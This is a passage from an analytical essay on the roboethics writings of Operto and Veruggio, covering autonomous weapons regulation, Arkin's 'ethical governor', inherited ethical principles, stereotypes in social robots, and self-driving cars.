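Her claim about priorities is stronger. Armies were already using robots in 2008, and no robot then had a plausible claim to rights. Veruggio said in 2010 that people should ensure human rights for everyone on earth before discussing those of robots. Taken literally, this would postpone discussion of robot rights, and of animal welfare, indefinitely, but it was sensible advice for a small new field with limited time. In 2026 the moral status of machines remains unsettled. Both philosophers and people who build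 AI systems now argue about it, so it is no longer easy to call the debate ridiculous.

### Robots in war

In the May 2008 essay, Operto wrote that so-called intelligent weapons were turning into "autonomous robots with a license to kill humans". She argued that humanity was building, more or less knowingly, a new class of predators that were very intelligent as robots but stupid in human terms.

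She called a robot rebellion improbable and was not worried about it. (She had ended a 2004 entry by hoping that robots would not rebel, but this reads like a joke.) She feared instead that the algorithms for learning and autonomy were too complex for anyone to foresee every detail of a robot's behaviour in a hostile environment. A robot could also malfunction, by accident or through enemy action, and people could use it for illicit purposes. She therefore reported, with evident approval, a call by Veruggio and many other researchers for an international debate that would lead to regulation, as had happened with atomic, biological and chemical weapons.

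She explained the first of these dangers more clearly in her 2018 article on civilian machines. A learning robot starts with a stock of situations and responses and adds its own experience. Designers cannot imagine every situation, so the robot relies on statistics, and more examples make it better but do not make it certain. She reported that the Roadmap's editors and the partners in Ethicbots, a European research project, had both concluded that no designer, manufacturer or user could predict precisely what such a machine would do in a changeable human environment. The problem is worse on a battlefield, where some people are trying to deceive the machine.

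But unpredictability alone does not set robots apart, since nobody can foresee in detail what a frightened soldier will do, and ordinary weapons also misfire and fall into the wrong hands. The important difference is that a court can try a soldier but not a robot. Operto did not make this point in her essay. Veruggio came closer in 2010, when he alone answered an interviewer's question about military robots. He argued that only human beings, who have reason and free will, can bear moral responsibility, so only they may decide the fate of other people. He added that no nation or community could give a robot a "license to kill" by itself. Operto's essay had used that phrase two years earlier, but the argument is Veruggio's.

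On practical grounds, he also warned that robots could not distinguish bystanders from enemies as well as people can, that hackers could turn them against their own side, and that operators might come to see a war as a video game. He acknowledged a difficulty with his own position, since a human in the loop can make the robot respond too late.

Veruggio proposed adding a chapter on robots to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Operto had used the same comparison in 2008, but it is ambiguous because treaties ban biological and chemical weapons outright, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers. Verification would also be harder for robots, since an inspector can count warheads but can't easily tell from the outside whether a drone needs human permission to fire.

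Operto supported regulation in 2008, but by 2018 she seemed to favour something closer to a ban. She quoted, in her own translation, the hope of Veruggio and the philosopher Keith Abney that all cultures would come to regard building and using robots against human beings as a crime against humanity.

### Arkin's alternative

Ronald Arkin, who had served on the first IEEE roboethics committee, thought that engineers could build ethical limits into military robots. According to a newspaper account summarised in Fondazione Bassetti's *War Machines* (2010), he held that "ethical" robots could be designed to obey the laws of war and the military's rules of escalation. He expected them to behave better than human soldiers, who sometimes kill unlawfully out of fear, anger or revenge, though not perfectly. His design placed a separate check, the "ethical governor", between the robot's choice to attack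 and the weapon. The governor compares each proposed attack with rules drawn from the laws of war and blocks any attack that would break them. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Dabringer placed Arkin's interview directly after Veruggio and Operto's.

The governor answers part of Operto's argument. If it can stop an unlawful attack, it matters less that nobody can foresee how the learning system comes to propose one. But the governor has to distinguish a soldier from a farmer carrying a tool, and detect whether the soldier is surrendering. Those judgements depend on the fallible perception that Veruggio was worried about. The governor also does little to prevent illicit use, since somebody who captures a robot may be able to disable its governor.

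It also does not address an objection, which Fondazione Bassetti reported alongside Arkin's view, that states may go to war more readily when their own troops are out of danger. Military sources argued, by contrast, that operators who are not under fire have more time to decide. This is a fair point in favour of remote control, but it applies only when a person still makes the decision.

In 2018 Operto replied briefly to Arkin. She cited a 2012 paper of his for the idea that robots might develop a better ethics than humans have because passions would not disturb it. She answered that the key element of roboethics is human ethics, not an artificial one. This doesn't refute him, because Arkin's robots would follow rules that people wrote, and an ethics for designers could easily include a duty to build in such limits. The real disagreement is over whether anybody should let a robot make the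 decision at all.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, although Operto called them "non conventional arms". In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a binding treaty by 2026. The convention's expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement. No treaty of the kind Operto wanted was in force in December 2026.

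### Inherited principles and stereotypes

Veruggio and Operto wrote in 2006 that roboethics shared "sensitive areas" with computer ethics, information ethics and bioethics. Operto made a similar claim in 2010, when she said that roboethics took its principles from older fields. Her list that year was longer and included responsibility for possibly unintended uses in war. This is in slight tension with her description of military robots as a new class of predators, though principles from older fields can still apply to new weapons.

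Inherited principles are less helpful when cultures disagree about them. In 2018 Operto explained that the Roadmap's editors had relied on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2000), whose principles she described as universally accepted, "at least on paper". She acknowledged that many countries do not accept the principles, that the signatories do not fully apply them, and that robots may raise questions neither text covers. She also restored a criticism missing from the 2006 paper, that roboticists judge good and bad by the values of industrialised countries.

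Operto warned against stereotypes of gender, race and class in social robots. She reasoned that most people who buy these robots are not experts, so the robots have to express emotions in a way buyers understand without training. She traced the stereotypes that designers use for this to the "empiricist psychology school". But a stereotype may be what makes a robot easy to understand, so a designer who gives it up may produce a fairer machine that confuses first-time users. Operto did not say how to weigh fairness against ease of understanding.

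### Self-driving cars

In the 2018 article, Operto applied roboethics to self-driving cars, the closest she came to a full case study. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March, and much of the public discussion was about the trolley problem. In her version, a tram that cannot brake must turn towards either one old person or two children.

She thought the puzzle was interesting for philosophy students but confusing for anyone trying to understand real cars, because it gives the final decision to the vehicle. People make the important decisions much earlier. They choose how much autonomy the car will have, what its advertisements promise, how safe is safe enough and who takes over when something unexpected happens. They also decide whether a passenger's data may be sold, or used to raise an insurance premium. She called the hidden assumptions behind such choices "metaethics",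 a word philosophers normally reserve for questions about the nature of morality itself.

Operto drew a comparison with ordinary cars. She cited a World Health Organization figure that a crash at 80 kilometres an hour is 20 times as likely to kill a car's occupants as one at 30. Yet manufacturers kept making cars more powerful, and societies accepted the deaths and insured against them. She asked who had decided that speed was worth so many lives. She repeated a warning from Abbe Mowshowitz, an expert on computer ethics, that people who blame technology for such results are transferring their own responsibility to something imaginary.

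She wanted manufacturers to disclose their ethical choices and the risks, so that buyers could give informed consent. That would help buyers, but the woman who died in Arizona had not bought or agreed to anything.

Operto was also too quick to dismiss the trolley problem. A car's software has to determine how much room to leave a cyclist when that means moving closer to a lorry. This distributes risk between people, as the tram driver's choice does, but in tiny amounts and many times a day. She partly conceded this when she wrote that every technological choice implies an ethical theory, declared or not.
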